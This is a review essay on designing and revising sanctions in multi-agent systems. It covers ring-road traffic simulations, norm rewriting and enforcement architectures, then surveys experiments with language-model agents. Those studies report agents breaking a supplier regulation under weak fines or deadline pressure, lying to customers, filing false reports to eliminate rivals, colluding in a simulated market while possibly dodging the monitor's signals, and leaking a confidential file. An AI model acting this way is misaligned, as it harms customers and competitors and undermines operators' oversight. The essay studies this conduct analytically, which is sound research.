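The bounds can also lead the supervisor to choose a heavier sanction than necessary. In an example from the paper, 30% of agents break a norm that carries no sanction, and the bound drops below 30% only at a sanction of 4. The supervisor therefore raises the sanction to 4, although 2 would have reduced violations enough. It can discover this only by trying 2 later. On a platform that sometimes punishes agents by mistake, compliant agents punished in the meantime would receive the heavier sanction.

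### Twelve traffic experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the strategies on the ring road, using the same four types of car and three populations they had used to calculate the bounds. They ran 12 experiments, combining each population with four pairs of norms. Each pair set a speed limit of 3 or 8 metres per second and a minimum gap of 1 or 2 metres.

Each experiment had two contexts, one with 40 cars and an obstacle and the other with 80 cars and no obstacle. The council wanted the average trip to take less than 2.5 times as long as it would on an empty road. It also wanted fewer than 5% of cars standing still in light traffic and fewer than 25% in heavy traffic. Each context had 16 possible sets of sanctions, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 configurations. Including the other two combinations of traffic and obstacle would have raised the number to 65,536.

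The researchers varied the difficulty by choosing a different threshold for each experiment, from a 50% to a 99% chance of meeting the objectives, so an "acceptable" configuration was not always a good one. The share of acceptable configurations ranged from 1.2% (3 of 256) to 37.5% (96 of 256).

Each strategy was tested from all 256 starting points by counting how many times the supervisor revised the sanctions before reaching an acceptable configuration. n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed between 1 and 12 revisions on average, so it typically explored at most about 5% of the configurations.

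As a baseline, Dell'Anna and colleagues use a supervisor that picks untried configurations at random. They say it would explore an average of 98.8% of the configurations in the hardest experiment and 62.5% in the easiest. These figures are far too high, because they are the shares of unacceptable configurations, and a random search would explore that many only if it happened to try every unacceptable configuration first.

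The correct average is easy to calculate, although the paper does not do so. Suppose K of N configurations are acceptable and the supervisor tries them in random order. The K acceptable ones divide the others into K + 1 runs, which are equally long on average, and the supervisor has to get through only the first run. The expected number of failed tries is therefore

(N − K) / (K + 1)

In the hardest experiment, this is 253 / 4, or about 63 tries, which is 25% of the configurations. In the easiest, it is 160 / 97, or about 1.6 tries, which is less than 1% of them.

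The table compares this calculation with the average number of revisions that four of the strategies needed.

| Population | Speed limit, gap | Acceptable of 256 | Random search | Naive synergy | State-based | Naive sensitivity | n-CPT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly violating | 8 m/s, 2 m | 3 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 12.2 |
| Mostly compliant | 8 m/s, 1 m | 4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 8.0 |
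| Uniform | 8 m/s, 1 m | 6 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| Uniform | 8 m/s, 2 m | 8 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Mostly compliant | 8 m/s, 2 m | 17 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Mostly violating | 8 m/s, 1 m | 18 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Mostly violating | 3 m/s, 1 m | 24 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Uniform | 3 m/s, 2 m | 48 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Mostly compliant | 3 m/s, 2 m | 60 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
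| Mostly compliant | 3 m/s, 1 m | 72 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Uniform | 3 m/s, 1 m | 84 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Mostly violating | 3 m/s, 2 m | 96 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The strategies are clearly useful when acceptable configurations are rare. In the hardest experiment, n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed about a fifth as many revisions as random search would. Across all 12 experiments, it averaged about 6 revisions, compared with 19 for random search. In the easy experiments, the supervisor's choice of method made little difference, and in two of them n-CPT sensitivity analysis was slightly slower than random search.

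No strategy was best in every experiment. Naive synergy did very well in the uniform population with a limit of 8 metres per second and a gap of 1 metre. It just keeps pushing towards obedience, which suits a case where the speed limit helped only if every car obeyed it. It did much worse in the two hardest experiments, where a push in the right direction was not precise enough to find the three or four acceptable configurations. Naive sensitivity analysis had the worst average. Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute this to the way it calculates each change as if it were the only one and then makes all of them, as in the invented example.

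The best argument for n-CPT sensitivity analysis may be its reliability. In 11 of the 12 experiments, it never needed more than 19 revisions from any starting point, while naive synergy once needed 216. In the hardest experiment, however, n-CPT sensitivity analysis needed 162 from its worst starting point.

Even averages of 6 or 12 revisions are significant, because each revision is tested on real traffic. After every change, the supervisor has to wait until it has enough data to judge the new sanctions, and drivers have to put up with the bad ones in the meantime.

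### When the supervisor is wrong about preferences

In all 12 experiments, the supervisor had correct information about how much each type of car would pay to break a norm and how common each type was. It had only upper bounds on how often cars would break the norms, because that also depended on traffic, but those bounds were correct. The cars' preferences also never changed. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about mis-specified sanctions, because a designer who sets such a sanction is wrong about these preferences.

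If the supervisor knew nothing about preferences, most of its advantage would probably disappear. The bound would be 100% for every sanction, so the supervisor could not predict that any of them would reduce violations. Whenever it wanted a reduction, its search would find nothing and it would pick sanctions at random.

The supervisor may still succeed if it has the wrong amounts in mind. Suppose it believes that the cars are mostly compliant, when they are mostly violating, and speeding currently carries no sanction. It tries a sanction of 1 and expects at most 17% of cars to speed, but 80% do. It then tries 2 and expects at most 9%, but 75% speed. At 3, every car obeys, so the mistake has led to two extra revisions.

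That recovery requires the supervisor to try a high enough sanction. The heaviest sanction it considers is one unit more than the largest budget it assumes any car has. If some cars would pay 5 to speed but the supervisor assumes none would pay more than 2, it will stop at 3 and never try the 6 that would deter them.

Taking away the wrong thing is a worse error than taking away the wrong amount, because a supervisor that revises only the size of a sanction cannot correct it. On the file-sharing platform, such a supervisor could try every permitted deduction of reputation points on agents that place no value on points. It would record each one as a failure and finally settle on whichever happened to coincide with the best results. It could not switch to taking away bandwidth instead.

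Comparing the actual violation rate with the upper bound could catch this. If the rate is too high and the agents are able to obey, the supervisor could alert the designer or test a different kind of sanction instead of trying the next amount.

Besides refining rough bounds by watching violations, Dell'Anna and colleagues discuss several ways to relax their assumptions. If the information about preferences may be wrong, they suggest treating the bound as a prediction and using Bayesian optimisation. After each trial, this method updates its estimates of how well the untried options would work and how uncertain those estimates are. It uses both to choose the next trial. The supervisor could then use a surprising result at one sanction to revise its expectations about the others.

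For preferences that change over time, Dell'Anna and colleagues propose learning them again during operation and recalculating the bounds. The supervisor would also have to reconsider its past results. A 10-point penalty that failed with last month's agents might work with this month's, but the current supervisor would not return to it until it had tried everything else. If preferences change quickly, they suggest a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how variables change from one period to the next.

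Revising sanctions may fail even when preferences are stable, if agents remember earlier sanctions. The supervisor assumes that a configuration will work equally well whatever came before it, but the parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended. If a supervisor tries a small fine and then withdraws it, the original arrangement may no longer work. Agents might also pretend not to care about a sanction so that the supervisor drops it.

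The supervisor also becomes harder to use as the number of norms grows, because it needs a full ranking of each type's options. With three speeds, three gaps and three possible budgets for each, a car has 9 × 9 = 81 options to rank. Ten norms of the same kind would give about 3.5 billion. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest working with incomplete rankings. They also suggest revising only the norms whose violation rates most affect the objectives, which would help when each revision takes a lot of resources.

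A supervisor could in principle learn agents' preferences from their responses to incentives, using methods such as those of Zhang and Parkes or Ratliff and Fiez. But nobody seems to have combined these methods with the revision of sanctions and tested the result on agents whose preferences the supervisor did not know.

### Adjusting sanctions without a model of preferences

A regulator can also raise a sanction when too many agents break a norm and lower it when few do, without asking why. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, use this kind of approach for business contracts between agents. A contract may be unbalanced, letting one party gain by exploiting a flaw in its terms. Their mechanism adjusts deterrent sanctions in response to the population, without knowing how agents feel about risk or about one another. The aim is to keep compliance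 at a certain level with no more control than necessary, while allowing as many contracts as possible.

In this line of work, as Dell'Anna and colleagues describe it, sanctions become heavier the more often the regulator has to apply them, and the regulator constantly tries to lower them to give agents as much freedom as possible. This work also assumes that violations are bad for the system. The ring-road supervisor doesn't assume this and checks whether a norm helps, but it needs an estimate of the agents' preferences.

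Doing without such an estimate helps if the designer would have guessed wrong. But a simple rule for raising and lowering sanctions can work badly when agents respond only to sanctions above a high threshold. For example, an invented rule for the file-sharing platform, much cruder than a real mechanism would be, adds 10 points to the penalty after any round in which more than 10% of agents refuse and subtracts 10 points after any other round. As before, 60 of the 100 agents value a point at 0.1.

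The penalty starts at 10 and rises for eight rounds, while the same 60 agents keep refusing. At 90 points, everyone uploads. The rule then lowers the penalty to 80, the 60 agents refuse again, and the rule raises it back to 90. By the earlier measure of loss, the platform alternates between losing 207 units and losing 760. Its average loss is about 484, more than the 410 it lost under the original 10-point penalty.

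This problem arises because the platform constantly tries to lower the penalty. If it stayed at 90 points and tested 80 once every 20 rounds, its average loss would be about 235. It needs some tests, because otherwise it would never notice if the 60 agents left and a lighter penalty became sufficient.

If the 60 agents didn't value points at all, the rule would raise the penalty forever. A designer could cap the penalty and treat reaching the cap as a sign that the platform is taking away the wrong thing.

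### Rewriting the norm instead

Sometimes the rule needs changing more than the fine. In 2018, Dell'Anna and colleagues made a preliminary analysis of relaxing and strengthening norms, and their ring-road study left combining new sanctions with new rules for later work. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues present a method for rewriting the rules that doesn't require knowledge of agents' preferences. They point out that their earlier method for revising sanctions did require it.

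The norms are prohibitions, each with a condition that brings it into force, a state it forbids and a deadline that ends it. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

The method works from records of complete journeys. A person or a program labels each journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. In the traffic simulations, the labels depended on how long the journey took and how much carbon dioxide the car emitted. The method then generates possible revisions of the norm and chooses among them by how well they forbid the bad journeys and permit the good ones.

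Suppose 60 of 100 recorded journeys are good and 40 are bad. The 70 km/h limit forbids 35 of the bad journeys and allows 40 of the good ones, so it sorts 75 correctly. A limit of 80 km/h forbids 32 bad journeys and allows 56 good ones, so it sorts 88 correctly, and the method would select it.

This approach lets the objective and the norm concern different things. A council can't usefully prohibit collisions, since a driver doesn't fully control whether they happen, but it can learn from its records which speeds precede them. Deciding whether any norm sorts all the journeys correctly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore use a faster method that looks for a better norm instead of a perfect one. In their highway simulations, the revised norms sorted journeys significantly more accurately than the originals.

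This accuracy measures whether the norm forbids the right behaviour, not whether anyone will obey it. If drivers don't mind the fine, even a perfectly chosen speed limit won't change how they drive. Drivers may also behave differently under the new limit than in the old records. If 75 km/h was often a good speed when most cars kept below 70, it may stop being good once everybody drives at 75.

Changing the sanction is therefore more likely to help when agents break a useful norm, and rewording the norm is more likely to help when they obey a bad one. If the norm is bad and its sanction is also weak, fixing the sanction first could make things worse, because more agents would then obey the norm.

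### Who decides when to revise

The methods above do not specify who should make the revisions. The ring-road supervisor is a single program with authority over every norm. In a large open system, many agents may have to share that authority, and they would then need a way to coordinate.

Yan and colleagues describe a model of enforcement in which some agents detect violations and apply sanctions, a *controller* watches sanctioned agents to see whether the sanction worked, and a *legislator* uses the history of sanctions to update the norms and sanctions. The controller matters most when a sanction is mis-specified, because counting the penalties applied doesn't show whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

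*Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future*, Yan's doctoral project, divides revision into three tasks: detecting which regulations may need to change, designing the change and carrying it out. Yan proposes governing these tasks with norms as well. One norm defines the circumstances that count as a reason to revise, and another obliges particular agents to respond. This makes the procedure explicit, so people can inspect it and intervene. Different agents can also take on different tasks, whereas the ring-road supervisor does everything itself.

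The proposed framework organises revisions but does not tell an agent which sanction to choose. The agent responsible for design would still need a search like the ring-road supervisor's and information about what the other agents value. Yan calls adaptation an underexplored part of regulation, and in 2025 she listed a working prototype and tests in manufacturing as future work.

*A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) later presented a prototype for an assembly line that makes customised skateboards. The prototype adapts both the norms and the way the system enforces them. To enforce a norm, an agent normally detects an action, evaluates it and carries out any sanction. If enforcement becomes a bottleneck when time is short, one norm makes a shorter process without evaluation a requirement of the system, and another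 obliges a governing agent to introduce it. Under a heavy load, the system can also hand some enforcement over to the agents that run the workstations.

Yan and colleagues present the prototype without reporting any measurements of how well these changes work. Skipping evaluation should make enforcement faster. But evaluation is the step where an enforcer would notice that an agent had a good excuse or had not broken the norm, so skipping it could also weaken deterrence by producing more wrongful sanctions.

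Governing revision with norms raises the problem of preferences again. A manufacturer that builds its own governing agent can program the agent to carry out its duties. If an outside party supplied the agent, the manufacturer would need a sanction for neglecting those duties, and would have to find out what the agent minds losing.

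## Whether sanctions work on language-model agents

Finding out what an agent minds losing is harder if the agent runs on a language model. The programmer of a simulated car on the ring road wrote down the car's budget, but a language model has no equivalent. Developers train it on human writing and then to follow instructions, and whoever deploys it gives it a goal in a prompt.

A penalty could matter to a language-model agent because it reduces something the prompt tells the agent to pursue, such as profit. It could also matter because of habits the model picked up in training, such as treating a legal requirement as binding whatever the consequences. In an open system, the designer usually can't see the prompts, and only testing the model can reveal its habits.

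### Varying the fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt asked the assistant to be cost-conscious and mentioned a state regulation on buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400.

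The researchers used four levels of enforcement:

- no mention of a penalty
- an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400, for an expected fine of about $480
- a "possible" audit with a fine of $4,800, for an expected fine of about $2,400
- a "likely" audit with a fine of $7,200, for an expected fine of about $5,760

The expected fines are based on assumed audit probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, which the models were never given. A company that cared only about money would break the rule at 20% and 50% and obey it at 80%.

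The prompt also varied in whether it commanded compliance, stated only that a regulation existed, or added that certified suppliers were not mandatory. The table shows how often seven of the models complied.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine | Not mandatory, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
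| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

When the prompt included a command to comply, the small fine cut Gemini's compliance from 100% to 34%, and the large fine brought it back to 100%. The small fine did not change compliance in five of the twelve models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen. Each percentage comes from 15 to 25 trials and has a confidence interval roughly 20 points wide, so the drops for Gemini and Gemma are real, but Kimi's drop to 93% could be chance.

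Some models that had always or almost always complied under a command complied less often when the prompt only stated that the regulation existed. The small fine then lowered compliance in half of the twelve models, including from 93% to 40% for Kimi and from 60% to 8% for Grok.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the fines at the Haifa day-care centres. The resemblance is striking, but the small fine always came with the news that an audit was unlikely, so the models may have treated the fine as a price or just responded to the weak enforcement. Varying the fine while holding the chance of an audit constant would help to separate these explanations. Each trial also started afresh, so the experiment could not test whether the effect outlasts the fine, as it did in Haifa.

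Because the company would pay these fines rather than the assistant, the results show how a model weighs its employer's money against a rule. They provide little evidence about whether the model minds being punished itself. For many real systems, the designer may only need to know how the model weighs its employer's money, since an operator would pay the fine there too.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), a Qwen model simulated people in several countries, and the simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the stated punishments became more severe. But the model was playing human characters, so the result is evidence about how it expects people to respond to punishment. It may behave differently when it acts for itself or for a company.

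### Trade-offs that change with the wording

To set a penalty, a designer needs the agent to give money roughly the same weight from one situation to the next, and Gemini did not. It always complied with a command backed by the large fine, but only 18% of the time when the prompt said that certified suppliers were not mandatory. The expected fine was the same in both cases, and more than twice the extra cost of a certified supplier. A designer who used the first case to estimate how much weight Gemini gave money would have been badly wrong about the second.

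Other small changes affected compliance as much as the fines did. In trials with the small fine and the plain statement of the rule, news that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or below for all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever users asked fully reversed the deadline's effect only for Qwen.

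Okamoto and colleagues found that models sensitive to wording or to fines in the first experiment also tended to give way under later pressures. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models these would be. A designer could therefore learn something useful about a particular model by testing it. On an open platform, though, an operator can switch to another model or rewrite the prompt overnight, and the results would no longer apply.

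Language models may also react to a penalty without working out their best response. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace where sellers lose reputation when customers complain, with some tolerance for occasional complaints. A model told to exploit this tolerance lied far more than it could get away with. Harm to customers was 0.24 to 0.35 on the study's scale under rules that reacted continuously to complaints, and 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that penalised the seller only when complaints crossed a threshold, because the seller could keep making sales between penalties. The best version of the seller's strategy would have caused harm of only 0.023 under the proposed continuous rule, so a designer who assumed perfect calculation would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

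### Removing agents that others report

Whether removal works depends less on what agents value, because a removed agent can no longer break the system's norms. Ye and Steinhardt, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used removal as the only sanction in three simulations. Marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users in the first, pairs of chatbots competed to give the better answer in the second, and fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse in the third. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

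Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to comply with the norms and half were not. The researchers produced the second half either by training a model further on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, or by prompting it. The prompts ranged from telling the model to win at all costs to telling it to misuse the reporting system.

The simplest mechanism removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as agents with the harmful training, because the harmfully trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a marketing agent or chatbot gains when any rival is removed, whereas a fishing agent gains most when agents that overfish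 are removed.

The false reports bring q − e in the compliance condition close to zero, so even an agent that strongly prefers to avoid removal has little reason to obey.

The mistaken assumption here seems to be about what the *reporters* wanted. Ye and Steinhardt do not put it this way, but removing every reported agent makes sense only if agents report because they want others to follow the norms. Some of these agents wanted fewer competitors, so the sanction rewarded them by removing one.

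The researchers tried several repairs. One has a small language model check each report before anyone is removed. Another does the same and also removes any agent whose report fails the check. Two more give each agent a reliability score as a reporter:

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent's score starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the platform checks the accusation once that total reaches 2/3. So a new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same agent.

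In the escalating version, an agent's first false report counts as 3 false reports instead of 1, its second as 6 and its third as 9. One false report lowers a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/3, compared with a drop to 1/2 under the simple version. The agent then needs 6 confirmed reports to return to 2/3. It needs 18 after two false reports and 36 after three. Under the simple version, it needs 2, 4 and 6 confirmed reports after one, two and three false reports.

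To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as the simulation proceeds. They then divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 means the mechanism does no better than chance. The table shows the results for the agents with harmful training.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
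|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism wrongly removes half as many compliant agents as the simplest one while catching the same share of violators. The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters was less reliable, because although it worked very well against agents that constantly filed false reports, it also removed honest agents that made a mistake. In the marketing simulation with agents told to win by any means, it caught as many violators as the escalating score but removed about twice as many compliant agents.

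The figures are noisy. The table gives 2.76 for the escalating score in the marketing simulation, averaged over eight runs, but a separate four-run test of the same score gave 3.40. Differences between mechanisms that are smaller than this therefore mean little.

The study shows how to aim a sanction at the right agents, but not whether agents mind the sanction. The researchers never varied it, and they measured which agents were removed rather than whether the threat of removal improved agents' behavior. The reliability score may be the more instructive penalty because it takes away an agent's influence over future removals, which is what a false reporter is trying to use.

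### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested fines on agents whose goal was profit. Two agents each ran a firm that could sell two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Such firms can collude without communicating if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

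The researchers use the compliance condition without wrongful sanctions. The gain is the extra profit from colluding, and they assume that firms value a fine at its monetary amount.

They compared three arrangements. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, the prompt included a written constitution that prohibited collusion, but nobody enforced it. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits to reduce their fines. Each round, firms also received a notice explaining what the program was monitoring and how to recover.

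Each arrangement had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No restraint | Written constitution | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

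Sanctions reduced the average collusion rating in all six pairings. The constitution made no reliable difference, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the rating was higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

This is good evidence that the whole package of monitoring, notices and penalties changed behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the fines, because no arrangement used notices alone and the main comparison used only one schedule of fines. The program also monitored the same signs of collusion that the researchers used for their ratings, so firms may have learned to avoid those particular signs. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines themselves may account for some of the fall.

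The threat did not usually prevent collusion from starting. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about mis-specified sanctions is that its designers knew what the firms wanted. They gave the agents the goal of making profit, and the fines reduced that profit. An agent told to maximise its market share at any cost might have ignored the same fines, but the experiment did not include one.

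Written rules can still work, despite the result for the constitution. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a planning agent a confidential file and a choice between an internal specialist and an outside one, who could receive the file only with permission. The reward for using the outside specialist was always 10, while the reward for using the internal one was 10, 8, 5 or 2. Agents with no rule against using the outside specialist never did so improperly when the rewards were equal, but did so 20.8% of the time when the internal reward was 2. Averaged over all four reward levels, the violation rate was 12.0% with no rule, 7.0% with a brief rule and zero in 384 trials with a detailed one.

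The contrast may arise because sending a file to the wrong organisation is a single act that a rule can describe exactly, whereas dividing a market happens over many rounds, and each step can look like an ordinary business decision. Zero violations in 384 still doesn't guarantee that the detailed rule will always prevent them. A prompt that combined the same rule with information about the file's original permission led to 7 violations.

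Abdullah X also tested regimentation. A program that checked every transfer against the file's original permission let no violations through. It blocked attempts in 51 of 384 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the job properly. A second program, which relied on a permission label that could change when the agent altered the file, let 22 violations through.

### Agents that pay to punish each other

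In the experiments so far, a central program applied the sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the agents apply sanctions themselves and gave them no goal in the prompt, so the agents' behaviour had to come from training.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in the group's common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1.

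These sanctions could be heavy enough to deter. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gives up 20 × 1.6 / 7 = 4.6 tokens from the pot, so it gains about 15.4. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18. But each punisher has to spend a token of its own, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to the others.

In the human experiment that the researchers adapted, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and almost always chose the group with sanctions, but they hardly ever punished anyone. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and relied entirely on rewards. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally did worse. For example, copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Sanctions do not deter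 the agents that most need deterring if those agents can avoid them by joining another group.

The paper's title names reasoning as the cause, but its results are mixed. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 per round, below the 40 that agents earn if nobody contributes or punishes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that more recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first, so reasoning cannot be the only cause.

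The experiment can't show how much the sanctions themselves increased contributions, because agents chose their own group and cooperative agents may have preferred the group with sanctions. But it does show that a designer should not count on language models to punish each other as people do.

### Better institutions or better agents

Generalizing from their market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that agents need not accept a norm or care about anyone else, because a well-designed institution can make compliance the most profitable choice even for purely selfish agents. The designer then has to get one set of public rules right but does not have to change any agent's preferences.

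Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this cannot be sufficient. They start from the theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover every situation that matters. They prove that when contracts can't distinguish all the relevant situations, some welfare is lost, and no common set of rules can recover it. As a remedy, they propose prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others as well as their own.

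Suppose that on the file-sharing platform, refusing an upload always saves an agent 4 units, but the file is worth 10 to the requester in half of cases and only 1 in the rest. The agent can tell which case it is in, but the platform's rules cannot depend on the difference. A selfish agent faces the same gain and the same penalty either way, so it either uploads every time or refuses every time. Over one request of each kind, uploading both files produces 10 + 1 − 8 = 3 units, and refusing both produces nothing. Uploading only the valuable file is best, producing 10 − 4 = 6. No penalty achieves this with selfish agents, but an agent that gives others' gains at least half the weight of its own would do it without any penalty.

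The proof is consistent with the market experiment because it concerns the loss that remains under the best possible rules and does not rule out sanctions preventing a great deal of harm. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a system by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when language-model agents could track reputations and cut ties with defectors. But success against one measurable kind of collusion does not show that rules can handle situations nobody anticipated.

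The harder disagreement is about whether designers can get prosocial agents. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability*, Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial by adding an instruction to maximise the group's welfare. Their result shows what happens when agents have this goal, but leaves open whether operators would give it to them. On an open platform, an operator can gain by leaving the instruction out. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, warns that prosocial prompts and training may stop working when agents face real incentives and models become more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that these methods help only where providers and users decide to use them.

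An agent that cooperates in a simulation may be helping others for their sake or for its own benefit, and its cooperation alone doesn't show which. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes experiments that vary the possible reasons separately and infer the motive from what the agent does. On the file-sharing platform, one test would ask an agent to upload a file when no other agent could find out that it had, and when uploading wouldn't affect its score or earn it future favours. If the agent stopped uploading, it would need a sanction it cared about to keep it cooperating. If it continued, it might care about the requester, or it might only be following a habit from training. A further test could make the file useless to the requester and check whether the agent still sent it.
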